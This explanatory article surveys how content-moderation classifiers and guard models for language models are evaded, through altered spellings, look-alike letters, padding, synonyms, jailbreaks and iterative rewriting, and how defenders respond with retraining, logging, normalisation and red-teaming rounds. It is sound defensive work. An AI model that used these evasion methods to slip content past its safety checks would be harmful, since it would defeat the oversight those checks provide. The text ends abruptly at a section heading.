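# Retraining content-moderation classifiers on known evasions and logging their mistakes: methods, evidence and limits

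## How moderation classifiers are evaded, and the two defences

Content moderation means sorting posts, messages and images into those a service allows and those its rules forbid. Large services receive far more material than people could review, so they leave the first decision to a content-moderation classifier, a machine-learning model that labels content as allowed or as violating a policy. Companies that run chatbots use the same kind of model to check users' requests and the chatbot's replies.

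People who want to get forbidden material past a classifier can change the text until the classifier passes it, while keeping the meaning clear to readers. Such a change is called a perturbation, and a violating text that a classifier is known to have passed is called a bypass example. The practice predates chatbots, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists work from 2004 that used it against spam filters.

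In June 2025 Kieran Evans, Kasimir Schulz and Kenneth Yeung of the security company HiddenLayer got text past moderation classifiers with small spelling changes. In its report on their work, The Hacker News (2025) gave some advice on choosing a model and recommended combining two defences: training the classifier on examples of the bypass, and logging its misclassifications to look for patterns that suggest manipulation. The article gave no figures for how well either defence works. It also did not address how a retrained classifier handles evasions missing from its training examples, or how to log mistakes that nobody has noticed.

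### Scores and thresholds

According to its documentation, OpenAI's free moderation service takes text or an image from a developer and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence. A higher score means higher confidence that the content belongs in the category. The service also returns a yes or no for each category and one overall flag.

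A classifier gives each text $x$ a score $s(x)$ and flags the text if $s(x) \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold. If the operator lowers $\tau$, the classifier passes fewer violating texts (misses, or false negatives) but flags more innocent ones (false alarms, or false positives).

An operator cannot reorder a classifier's scores by changing the threshold. If a real threat scores 0.62 and a fight scene from a novel scores 0.65, any threshold low enough to flag the threat also flags the scene. Only a change to the model itself can rank the threat above the scene, which is why people retrain classifiers instead of only adjusting the threshold. A successful perturbation causes the same problem by lowering a violating text's score into the range of harmless texts.

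A model's ability to score violations above acceptable content varies a lot by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports a measure that combines, across all possible thresholds, the share of flags that are correct and the share of violations caught, with 1 as a perfect result. The model got 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment. Part of that gap may come from how common each category was in the test data, but an operator who used one threshold for every category would get very different balances between wrong flags and missed violations. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service, and warns developers in its documentation that policies built on particular scores may need recalibration.

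### Guard models around a language model

A guard model is a content-moderation classifier that checks a language model's inputs or outputs. An input check reads the user's request before the language model starts to answer, and an output check reads the answer. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model give an answer its safeguards should prevent. To succeed, it has to get past every check the operator has installed and still work on the language model.

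Chatbots usually show their answers word by word, so a check on the output may come too late. OpenAI's service returns its scores for a streamed answer only once the whole answer exists, by which time the user may have read it. The operator can hold the answer back until the check is done, but *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) points out that this removes the speed advantage of streaming. Newer guard models therefore score the answer as it is generated. The guard in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) checks the prompt first and then every token, the word or word-fragment that a language model produces at each step. The guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) runs again at each sentence boundary, returns a single probability of harm, and stops the answer when that probability exceeds a threshold. *PGuard* (2026) calibrates separate thresholds for the request and the answer,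 and for text alone and text with images.

An output check has an advantage against altered prompts because the attacker writes the prompt but not the answer. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* similarly observes that the evidence of harm is usually in the answer, while intent in a prompt can be subtle. This advantage can fail, since an attacker can also ask for a disguised answer. A guard can also appear to check answers while using only the prompt. *HaloGuard 2.0* notes that a guard can score well this way because almost all the harmful answers in typical training datasets turn harmful at the very start. It tests for this with matched pairs, which give the same prompt one safe and one unsafe answer, so a guard must read the answer to tell them apart.

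According to NIST, recent methods can evade a classifier without knowledge of its workings, typically with fewer than about 1,000 queries, and attacks built against one model often work against another. Real attackers may use even simpler methods. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 that someone had altered to evade the detector, using simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of mathematical optimisation. A defender who trains a classifier only against elaborate laboratory attacks could miss these simpler ones.

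### Adversarial training, in theory and in practice

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs chosen or built to make it fail, with the correct labels attached. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that later work mostly starts from. Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small, where the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how wrong the model is on an input $x$ with correct label $y$. Mądry and colleagues let an adversary alter each input first:

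$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In the formula, $S$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. For each input, the attacker chooses the perturbation $\delta$ in $S$ that maximizes the model's loss, which is the inner maximum. The expectation averages this worst-case loss over the data distribution $D$. The defender then chooses the model parameters that minimize that average, which is the outer minimum. If the result is close to zero, the model resists every perturbation in $S$ on practically all inputs from $D$.

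That guarantee is strong and hard to reach, even for images, where a computer can find damaging perturbations by following the slope of the loss. Mądry and colleagues' best network for handwritten digits kept an accuracy of more than 89% under the strongest attacks they tried, and their network for small photographs kept 46%. Text is harder. Nobody can add a small number to a word, so $x+\delta$ has to stand for a rewritten text that keeps the original meaning. Even a 20-word message has $5^{20}$ variants, or about 95 trillion, if each word has five readable spellings.

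So practice does something simpler. A team collects bypass examples, attaches the correct label to each, adds them to the old training data and retrains. With $n$ ordinary examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and $m$ collected bypass examples $b_j$, the retrained model minimises

$$\frac{1}{n+m}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} L(\theta, b_j, \text{violating})\right]$$

Retraining on known evasions replaces the inner maximum with a list of the variants defenders happened to catch. The worst loss over all variants of a text is at least as large as the loss on those in the list, and may be far larger, so a classifier can label every collected example correctly and still let through a similar variant. It may also learn something more general from the examples. Only tests can show whether it has, with the attack success rate (the share of attack attempts that get through) measured separately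 on seen attacks, which are of a kind represented in the training data, and on unseen attacks, which are not.

Even a perfect solution of the original formula guarantees nothing outside $S$. If $S$ contains only spelling changes, the guarantee does not cover the same request in another language or recast as a story. The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) likewise states that adding adversarial examples to training data does not guarantee protection against new kinds of attack. The guarantee also depends on $D$, so it weakens with drift, the change over time in the inputs a classifier receives.

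Defenders can cover more evasions by, for instance, generating variants of one observed attack, but some variants may change so much that they become harmless sentences. If these are still labelled "violating", they teach the classifier to raise false alarms. OpenAI's information sheet for developers describes a case where the added training data included harmless examples. To reduce bias around demographic groups, OpenAI took sentence templates that tended to be classified as hateful and filled the blank with either a demographic group, to make a hateful example, or a random object, to make a safe one. Adding 69,000 such examples raised an earlier model's average score on hateful content, on the same measure as above, from 0.417 to 0.551. The problem was bias rather than evasion, but the method of adding targeted, correctly labelled examples is the same.

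Retraining has drawbacks besides the labelling work. NIST notes that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered data, and that generating fresh attacks during training takes a lot of computation. It also notes that researchers have repeatedly published defences after weak tests, only for others to break them, which is a reason to distrust good results. In one such exercise, attackers bypassed 13 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

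### Where mistakes come to light

Retraining a classifier requires examples of its mistakes, which turn up in different parts of a moderation system. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Google, divides that system into four stages: labelling, detection, review and appeals, and auditing. The survey is mainly about what language models can do at each stage, but the stages can also be used to sort errors by where somebody could notice them.

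Errors in labelling the training data are the hardest to see later, because the classifier reproduces them. Teams increasingly use language models to label the data. Kath and colleagues cite Zhang, Hangya and Fraser (2025), who found that some models trained to follow instructions label too little text as abusive, while some tuned with human feedback label too much. These biases ran in the same direction across several datasets. People also disagree, especially about implied abuse, so the natural check is to compare how several labellers label the same text.

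Detection runs on live traffic, and running a large model on every post costs too much. Platforms therefore use a small, fast classifier for most posts and send the doubtful ones to a larger classifier. When the two disagree, one of them is wrong, so the disagreement is worth recording. These records miss violating posts that the small classifier confidently passes, because those posts never reach the larger one.

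Review and appeals begin once the classifier has flagged something. A human moderator checks the flag, or the person who posted the content contests it, and false alarms can be corrected. But moderators don't always catch them. The survey cites research in which fluent machine-written explanations led moderators to accept wrong ones as logical, so reviewers may be less likely to correct a system's mistaken flags when it explains them.

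Auditors examine the whole system over time. They compare error rates between groups of people, attack the classifier on purpose, and check whether its verdicts stay stable. Kath and colleagues cite a finding by Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) that scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, varied enough between evaluation periods to change the ranking of the language models being tested. Auditing matters most for misses because it is the only stage where someone looks for content that the classifier let through. However, deliberate attacks find only the weaknesses that auditors think to test for.

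### The logging loop

A misclassification log records confirmed or suspected misses and false alarms, with their context. To use it as a defence, a team records errors, confirms them, groups them, investigates them and retrains the classifier, then repeats the process.

A useful record includes the text, the verdict, the scores, the threshold in force and the model version. The version matters because a score of 0.4 from last year's model may not mean the same thing as a 0.4 from this year's. Interpreting the scores also requires knowing how the service assigns them. For example, OpenAI's moderation model returns a score of 0 for an image without text in every category that covers text only, so that 0 does not show that the image is harmless. OpenAI suggests using the category scores for logging, audit trails and human-review queues.

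Confirming means that someone checks whether the classifier was in fact wrong. The people who check can also make mistakes, so when Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, measures how often its enforcement is correct, it may give a sample to two labellers and bring in a third if they disagree. Confirmation also protects against poisoning, in which an attacker plants training data to make the model err in a way the attacker wants. Anyone who can report a "mistake" can try to get such data into the log. Kath and colleagues cite research in which altering 1% of a language model's fine-tuning data was enough to plant a hidden trigger.

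Grouping puts similar cases together by wording, method, account or time. One odd spelling may mean little, but forty messages with the same odd spelling from a dozen new accounts in one afternoon may be a campaign, a set of related evasion attempts by one actor or a coordinated group. An investigator can then look at the accounts as well as the texts. This step conflicts with privacy. OpenAI says that it trains its moderation model on de-identified data from real use, which is enough for retraining, but investigators cannot use a log with no links to accounts to tell that forty messages came from the same few people.

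The confirmed cases then go into the training data, and the loop starts again. Urgent cases can be handled more quickly. In LLM-Sentry, a system that Kath and colleagues describe, the detector consults a hand-curated list of malicious and benign prompts, so adding a newly found attack to the list takes effect without retraining.

Security specialists have recognised logging as a defence for some time. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024) announced in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* that MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, had added logging to ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and countermeasures to them. The entry covers records of access to models, including each call to them. These records can be used to look for mistakes, but they do not themselves show which verdicts were wrong.

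### Why misses are hard to log

Users have a reason to complain when a classifier removes a harmless post, but every reason to keep quiet when it lets their forbidden post through. On a public platform, other users may report the post. In a private conversation with a chatbot, however, the only human reader is often the person who wrote the evasion.

An invented but realistic example shows how lopsided the resulting log becomes. A service handles 10 million messages a day, of which 1,000 violate its policy. Its classifier is very good, catching 99% of the violations and falsely flagging only 0.1% of the other messages.

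| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Allowed | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 10,989 | 9,989,011 | 10,000,000 |

Reviewers who work through the flags find about ten false alarms for every correct flag, so they can log false alarms as part of that work. The 10 misses are among nearly 10 million unflagged messages, so random checking finds about one for every million messages read. A team that reads 10,000 unflagged messages a day would take 100 days, on average, to find one miss.

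Reviewer error makes rare misses harder to identify. Suppose one in a million allowed messages is a real violation, and a reviewer wrongly marks one allowed message in a thousand as violating. Reviewing a million allowed messages would then yield about 1,000 false misses and one real one. If two reviewers erred independently at that rate and counted only the cases they agreed on, about half of those cases would still be wrong.

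In the same example, careless retraining can add far more false alarms than catches. If the team adds bypass examples and retrains, and the false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the classifier raises roughly 10,000 more false alarms a day and makes at most 10 more catches.

Large platforms know they can learn little about what their systems miss from what those systems flag. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems found over 97% before anyone reported it, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure, but added that this rate did not show what it was missing. The company prefers to measure prevalence, which Meta estimates by sampling content views and calculating the percentage that were of violating content. This measure counts both what the systems missed altogether and what they caught too late. Few companies published such estimates in 2023, and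 *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) lists Facebook, YouTube and Snap as the only known examples.

Random sampling works for Facebook's purpose because hate speech there was common enough to appear in the samples. The 2023 paper gives 2 in 1,000 as an example of a published figure. At that rate, 10,000 random samples contain about 20 violations, whereas at one in a million they almost always contain none.

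For rare violations, statisticians have a better method than plain random checks. They sample some items more heavily than others, record each item's chance of selection, and weight the results to correct for the imbalance. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) builds on this method. Suppose 9 of the 10 misses in the example are among the 100,000 unflagged messages with the highest scores, just under the threshold. Reading 10,000 of these messages, chosen at random, finds 0.9 misses a day on average instead of 0.01. Each message in this group had a one-in-ten chance of selection, so each miss found counts as ten in the estimate of the total.

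The tenth miss is hard to find because a good evasion scores like an ordinary harmless message, well below the threshold, and sits among the other 9.9 million. A team that reads 1,000 of those a day will almost never find it, and on the day it does, the weighting adds almost 10,000 to the estimated number of misses, when the true number is 10. Sampling by the classifier's own score is therefore weakest against the evasions that fool the classifier most completely. To find those, a defender needs a source that does not depend on that score, such as user reports, red-teaming (paid or invited attempts to make the system fail) or a second detector that reads the same traffic.

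## Toxicity detectors retrained on altered words

A toxicity detector is a content-moderation classifier that scores how rude, hateful or threatening a text is. Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered free since 2017, was the standard detector in research for most of the past decade. News sites used it to sort readers' comments, and at its peak it processed 500 million requests a day (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*).

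Researchers found ways around Perspective almost at once. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (February 2017), Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues took nine insulting sentences from Perspective's demonstration page and slightly altered the spelling or punctuation of the insults. The toxicity scores fell from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%. An alteration that worked on a word in one sentence was likely to work on the same word in others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of working spellings. The team also added "not" to the original sentences, which turned the insults into denials, but the scores were still between 65% and 84%. The scores seemed to depend much more on particular words than on the rest of the sentence.

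Hosseini and colleagues considered adversarial training as a remedy but doubted that anyone could train a model on every variant of every word. Arithmetic supports their doubt. If each letter of a ten-letter word has five look-alikes that readers accept, each position can hold six characters and the word has $6^{10} = 60{,}466{,}176$ spellings. A team that collected 10,000 of them would have about one in 6,000, for one word and one kind of alteration. If attackers find a sixth look-alike for each letter, the total rises to $7^{10}$, about 282 million.

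No list of strings can keep up with that, so retraining has to teach the classifier something that also holds for the missing spellings.

### Early experiments with retraining

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, tested seven hate-speech classifiers against six automatic alterations. Two changed letters inside words, two changed the boundaries between words, and two added harmless words to the end. As a defence, the team applied an alteration to a copy of the training data, retrained the classifier on the original and altered data together, and tested it on the same kind of alteration.

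The table shows results for two of the seven classifiers, one that works from words and one that works from short runs of characters. The two scored nearly the same on unaltered text. The scores are F1 on hateful texts, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hateful texts caught. A perfect score is 1.

| Alteration | Character model | Character model, retrained | Word model | Word model, retrained |
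|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | – | 0.76 | – |
| Typing errors | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Digits in place of letters | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| Spaces added | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Common words added | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Words from harmless texts added | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

A word model looks up each word in a fixed vocabulary and treats any other word as "unknown". Retraining adds altered words to the vocabulary, which works best when an alteration always gives the same result. The word model therefore recovered completely when letters were swapped for digits by a fixed rule. Its recovery from random typing errors was only partial, because a word can be mistyped in many ways and the training data covered fewer of the misspellings in the test. Removing the spaces turns a whole message into one unknown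 word, so retraining adds only complete messages to the vocabulary, which helps only if somebody sends exactly the same message again.

The character model held up better because a small change leaves most short runs of letters intact. Added spaces had not hurt its performance, but after retraining on them, its score on such texts fell from 0.75 to 0.71.

Adding harmless words made both types perform worse, because enough padding can outweigh an insult when a classifier weighs everything in the text. Gröndahl and colleagues point out that a text containing hateful material is hateful however much harmless material surrounds it, and they suggested checking only whether hateful terms are present. But people also swear in friendly messages, which this approach could wrongly flag. When the team inserted a swear word into "I love you", Perspective's toxicity score rose from 0.02 to 0.77.

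The same team put the nine altered sentences published in 2017 through Perspective again. They now scored between 0.38 and 0.94, with eight above 0.40, the limit below which Perspective called a text unlikely to be toxic. Jigsaw had evidently updated the model. But when the researchers combined two of their own alterations, all nine sentences scored below 0.40.

### How TaeBench was made

Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, later tried retraining with far more data. In *TaeBench* (2025), they ran 25 attack recipes. A recipe is a program that changes some characters in a toxic text, or swaps words for near-synonyms, to search for a version that a target classifier will not flag as toxic. Most recipes also limit how much the new text may differ from the original. Twenty of the recipes came from ToxicTrap, a suite of attacks introduced in *Towards Building a Robust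 Toxicity Predictor* (2024).

The team used toxic comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and offensive tweets as starting texts, and trained three toxicity classifiers of its own as targets. It relied on the fact that texts that fool one classifier tend to fool others too. Other teams can therefore use a ready-made collection to test or retrain their detectors, which saves a lot of time because running the ToxicTrap recipes against just one of the three classifiers took about 30 hours.

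The recipes produced 936,742 texts, but many were useless. A program can most easily get an insult past a classifier by removing the insult, and a classifier should not learn to flag the harmless text that results. In one case, a complaint about "incompetent idiots" running Seattle became a remark about "capable geeks". Other texts read as nonsense that no real attacker would post.

Zhu and colleagues therefore filtered the collection in four steps. They first removed exact duplicates, which left 475,248 texts. A grammar checker reduced these to 425,048, and a classifier they had trained on human judgements of naturalness reduced them to 401,782. Finally, they kept only the texts that both a prompted language model and a fine-tuned toxicity classifier labelled toxic. The remaining 264,672 texts make up TaeBench.

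Human annotators checked 200 raw texts and 200 filtered ones. They judged 88.5% of the raw texts toxic and 79.6% natural, compared with 94.2% and 86.0% of the filtered texts. With samples this small, each figure has a margin of error of plus or minus three to six percentage points, so the filter probably helped, but by an uncertain amount.

The filter was also wasteful. Annotators judged 88.0% of sampled texts toxic just before the last step, which removed about 137,000 texts. If the samples are representative, around 104,000 of those removed were still toxic. The language-model judge was right only 76% of the time, yet its verdict alone could remove a text. It removed toxic texts that it no longer classified as toxic, and these may include some of the best evasions in the collection.

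### Results for two detectors

Zhu and colleagues retrained DistilBERT, a small general-purpose language model that they turned into a toxicity classifier, and detoxify, an open-source toxicity detector from the company Unitary. They trained each first on about 1.5 million ordinary comments, and then on the same comments plus 197,734 TaeBench texts. As a control, they also tried the same number of unfiltered texts.

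The last training set in the table also contains harmless texts that the recipes altered until a classifier flagged them. Only 4,193 of these remained after filtering, so the team repeated them in training to balance them against the toxic ones.

| Detector and added training data | F1 on ordinary comments | Misses on altered toxic texts | False alarms on altered harmless texts |
|---|---|---|---|
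| DistilBERT, nothing added | 81.38% | 74.99% | 56.38% |
| DistilBERT, unfiltered texts | 79.24% | 16.55% | 76.31% |
| DistilBERT, TaeBench | 80.41% | 14.58% | 75.05% |
| DistilBERT, TaeBench and harmless texts | 82.04% | 16.29% | 53.02% |
| detoxify, nothing added | 84.04% | 54.28% | 1.59% |
| detoxify, unfiltered texts | 82.61% | 22.92% | 23.81% |
| detoxify, TaeBench | 82.82% | 23.25% | 23.02% |
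| detoxify, TaeBench and harmless texts | 82.39% | 22.92% | 3.97% |

Adding TaeBench to the training data, with no other change, cut DistilBERT's misses from about three in four to one in seven, and detoxify's from more than half to less than a quarter. F1 on ordinary comments fell by about one point.

The last column shows that retraining on altered toxic texts raised false alarms on altered harmless ones, by 19 percentage points for DistilBERT and 21 for detoxify. The detectors had apparently learned, in part, to treat alteration itself as a sign of toxicity, which would cause more false alarms for people who make typing errors or write in dialect. Adding altered harmless texts with the correct label removed all of the increase for DistilBERT and most of it for detoxify, and it barely changed the number of misses. The false-alarm rates for detoxify need some caution because they probably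 come from only 126 texts, the smaller of the study's two sets of altered harmless texts. Each rate matches a whole number of texts out of 126; 23.02%, for example, matches 29 texts.

AWS's *Build a robust text-based toxicity predictor*, a tutorial with a small experiment, shows the same pattern. Retraining on successful attacks cut one attack recipe's success rate from 52.4% to 19.8%, and the detector flagged 801 texts in an unaltered test set, up from 763.

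Filtering made little difference to retraining. The unfiltered texts reduced misses almost as much as the filtered ones for DistilBERT and slightly more for detoxify, although DistilBERT did about a point worse on ordinary comments. Filtering matters more for measurement, because if a test text has lost its toxic meaning, a detector that correctly passes it is counted as missing it. Based on the annotators' figures, a perfect detector would have an attack success rate of about 11% on the raw texts and 6% on TaeBench.

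Zhu and colleagues write that retraining made the detectors more robust to "unseen attacks". The test texts were new, but the study reports no test with an attack recipe left out of training, so the kinds of attack were already in the training data. The recipes had also generated the test texts in advance, against other classifiers, whereas a real attacker can keep trying until something passes the retrained detector. The AWS tutorial did attack its retrained model directly, but with the same recipe used in training.

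The team also used TaeBench to test detectors it had not retrained, including older models from OpenAI and Meta. Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, missed 77.2% of the altered Wikipedia comments, and OpenAI's moderation service missed 21.7%. These attack success rates should be read alongside the miss rates on unaltered text, because alone they exaggerate the effect of the alterations. Llama Guard had already missed 43.8% of the original toxic comments, and OpenAI's service had missed 24.1%, slightly more than after alteration. Some of these misses probably come from different definitions of toxicity.

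A low miss rate can be misleading too. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit the team ran with GPT-3.5, missed only 8.9% of the altered toxic comments, but it flagged 60.3% of the altered harmless ones.

### Normalising text and reading characters

Normalisation can deal with altered spellings without retraining, by converting a text to a standard form before the classifier processes it. A table with five look-alikes for each of the 26 letters has 130 entries. It converts all 60 million spellings of the ten-letter word in the example back to one, and it works for every other word too. When a new look-alike appears, perhaps among altered spellings collected from real posts, a moderator adds one line to the table and the fix takes effect immediately.

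Fixed rules also change harmless text. A rule that turns digits into letters garbles prices and dates, and one that turns Cyrillic letters into their Latin look-alikes garbles ordinary Russian. The operator can limit the damage by classifying both the original and the normalised version, but this causes more false alarms because the classifier has two chances to flag each harmless text.

Spell-checkers cover more than a table of look-alikes but are less predictable, and Hosseini and colleagues warned that they might raise false alarms. In experiments by Gröndahl and colleagues, a spell-checker repaired typing errors about as well as retraining did for six of the seven classifiers. For the seventh, F1 was 0.43 with the spell-checker and 0.61 with retraining. For character models, a simpler rule worked. If the operator removes all spaces in both training and use, adding or removing them has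 no effect. This lowered F1 on unaltered text by at most 0.03. Word models cannot use the rule because it leaves them no separate words to look up.

A normaliser can also be a trained model. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) describes one that rewrites a suspicious text in plainer form and passes the result to the classifier. After training with one classifier, the rewriter worked with three others without further training. It raised their accuracy on altered texts by 16.6% on average and lowered it by less than 1% on unaltered ones. The task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, so the figures may not hold for moderation. In moderation, the rewriter may also cause misses itself by turning a disguised insult into something polite.

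*Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2019) also proposes a model that cleans up the text, and it explains why retraining may fail. The defender has to know which words the attacker will alter and how, and the attacker can easily change both. The alterations also may not form a pattern that a model can learn, because many models split words into fragments, and swapping two letters changes the fragments completely differently from one word to the next. A model may then memorise the training examples and do worse on ordinary text.

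Models that read characters, or the bytes computers use to store them, avoid the problem with fragments. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a single byte-level model for many languages, which Jigsaw put into service. It has no fixed vocabulary, so it has no unknown words, and a misspelled insult still shares most of its bytes with the correct spelling. The team tested it on disguised but readable text, among other things, and reports that it did better than strong alternatives. Because a word becomes several bytes, such a model has to process longer sequences, and the team needed special techniques to make it fast enough for live traffic.

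Reading bytes does little against look-alike letters from another alphabet, because two letters that look identical to a person can have entirely different bytes. A byte-level model has to learn from examples which letters look alike, whereas a normalisation table lists them. Neither helps when an attacker replaces a word with a correctly spelled synonym or pads the message with harmless words, because every word is then spelled normally. Retraining can help against both tactics. A trained rewriter can help against synonyms, as the 2023 rewriter did against an attack that replaces words with them.

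### The closure of Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. Jigsaw stopped taking new requests for access after February 2026 and will not help users move to another tool. It says it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind.

Perspective's closure will leave a gap in the evidence about altered text. Perspective handled the altered spellings from 2017 much better a year later, but outsiders cannot tell whether Jigsaw had retrained it on such examples, normalised the input or changed something else. Hartmann and colleagues document that Jigsaw retrained the model without providing version numbers or a list of changes. They cite a comparison in which researchers scored the same prompts with an earlier and a later version. About 10,000 prompts moved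 from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which nearly halved the number labelled toxic. Because scores can shift this much on unaltered text, a change in the score of an altered sentence is weak evidence about resistance to evasion.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers will still be able to study those scores, but not to test new alterations on the model.

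### Whether protection carries over

The experiments above mostly tested detectors on the kind of alteration they had trained on. Omar and Mohaisen (2022), in *Making Adversarially-Trained Language Models Forget with Model Retraining*, kept the attack the same and changed the texts. They tested three existing classifiers on three sets of tweets, labelled for irony, hate and offensive language. The classifiers were right 74% to 93% of the time on unaltered tweets, but only 5% to 15% of the time after an attack replaced important words with similar ones.

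The researchers then retrained all three classifiers on altered tweets from the irony set. Accuracy on other altered tweets from that set rose by 52 to 66 percentage points, to between 63% and 78%. On altered tweets from the other two sets, it rose by only 6 to 9 points, to between 12% and 22%.

Omar and Mohaisen attribute the difference to drift. Their experiment is weak evidence for that, because the three datasets differ in task as well as age, and training on disguised irony may do little to help a classifier recognise disguised hate. It is better evidence that the benefit of retraining can depend on the texts used. Gröndahl and colleagues had found a similar dependence without any attack. Their two-class classifiers scored between 0.70 and 0.86 on data from the dataset they were trained on, but none scored above 0.51 on another dataset.

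*Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (2024) describes a direct test of whether training a toxicity detector against one type of perturbation protects it against others. The detector is trained on one type and tested on the rest. The paper compares detectors that are each trained on a single type with one trained on all types together.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports results for related models, including reward models, which rate a language model's answers during its training. The study covers attacks that swap words or characters and attacks that insert extra content. The more strongly the researchers trained a model against simple swaps, the better it resisted swaps in general. Training against one type of attack did not reliably protect against the other, although training reward models against insertions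 helped considerably against swaps.

These were not toxicity detectors, so the exception may not apply to moderation. The main result does fit what Gröndahl and colleagues saw, which was that altered spellings hid the insult from the classifier, while padding outweighed an insult that was still visible. A classifier can learn to recognise altered spellings and still be fooled by padding. A team that retrains on a log full of odd spellings should therefore test padding and synonyms separately. Some teams also train an attack generator alongside the classifier to keep producing new variants. Current systems are still far from safe against evasion. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (August 2026) found that iterative rewriting got past seven leading language models acting as moderators 80.3% of the time on average, with the harmful meaning still recognisable.

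## Classifiers trained in rounds against human attackers, 2019 to 2022

Most of the retrained toxicity detectors described above faced text that a program had altered in advance. Between 2019 and 2022, several teams instead trained classifiers against people, who could see how the model classified each attempt and adjust their attacks. In each round, people try to fool the current model, and the team labels the successful attempts, adds them to the training data and retrains the model. People then attack the new version in the next round.

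Later teams still use repeated rounds of attack and retraining, but language models now do much of the attacking, and AI companies run large red-teaming programmes against safeguards already in use. The early classifiers were small by today's standards, but the studies remain useful because they report how often people fooled the classifiers in each round and how retraining affected performance on ordinary text.

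### Build it, break it, fix it

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, borrowed the idea from secure programming, where some people write software and others look for its flaws. The team first trained a detector of offensive messages on Wikipedia comments. It then asked crowdworkers to write messages that they found offensive but the detector would label as safe. The team defined "offensive" as not OK to send in a friendly conversation with someone you had just met online. A worker could earn up to five points in a session and had two tries at each point. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original detector and the latest one. Each round produced 1,000 successful attacks.

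| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' average score out of 5 | 4.56 | 2.56 | 1.6 |
| Messages that passed every detector in use | 74.3% | 31.1% | 18.3% |
| Messages that passed the original detector | 74.3% | 75.8% | 83.2% |

The last row, which adds two of the published figures, shows that the original detector caught fewer of the workers' messages. It would have caught more if the scores had fallen just because the workers became tired or careless, so the retrained detectors had improved.

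As a control, the team collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no detector to beat. The next table gives F1 on offensive messages, in per cent.

| Detector | Wikipedia comments | Offensive messages written freely | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Retrained on freely written messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| Retrained on successful attacks | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

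The original detector scored zero because the test included only attacks that had fooled it. Retraining on attacks improved detection of other attacks much more than retraining on the same amount of ordinary offensive text did. In their attacks, the workers swore less and made more use of negation, figures of speech and remarks that require some knowledge of the world to understand. Swearing appeared in 18.2% of the freely written messages and 1.2% of the third-round attacks.

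On Wikipedia comments (first column), the detector retrained on attacks caught slightly more offensive text than the original, but the share of its flags that were wrong nearly doubled, from 15% to 29%. A likely reason is that nobody had asked the workers for harmless messages that the detector would flag. The harmless examples in the new training data came from friendly small talk, which is not much like an argument between Wikipedia editors.

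Dinan and colleagues then changed the task. They showed workers part of a conversation and asked for an offensive reply, using the best detector from the earlier rounds. The average score rose from 1.6 to 2.89, because a reply that is harmless by itself can be cruel after a particular question. The real jump may have been larger. If a share $p$ of messages gets through and a worker has two independent tries at each point, the expected score is

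$$5\left[1-(1-p)^2\right]$$

This gives 4.7, 2.6 and 1.7 for the first three rounds, close to the recorded scores. But in the conversation round, 76.8% of messages got through, which should have produced a score of about 4.7. The paper does not explain the mismatch.

Retraining on these replies worked better when the detector also received the preceding conversation, with an F1 of 66.4% compared with 59.0% without it. If the same words are acceptable in one exchange and offensive in another, a detector that reads only the reply cannot classify both correctly, however many examples it is trained on.

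### Four rounds of hate speech

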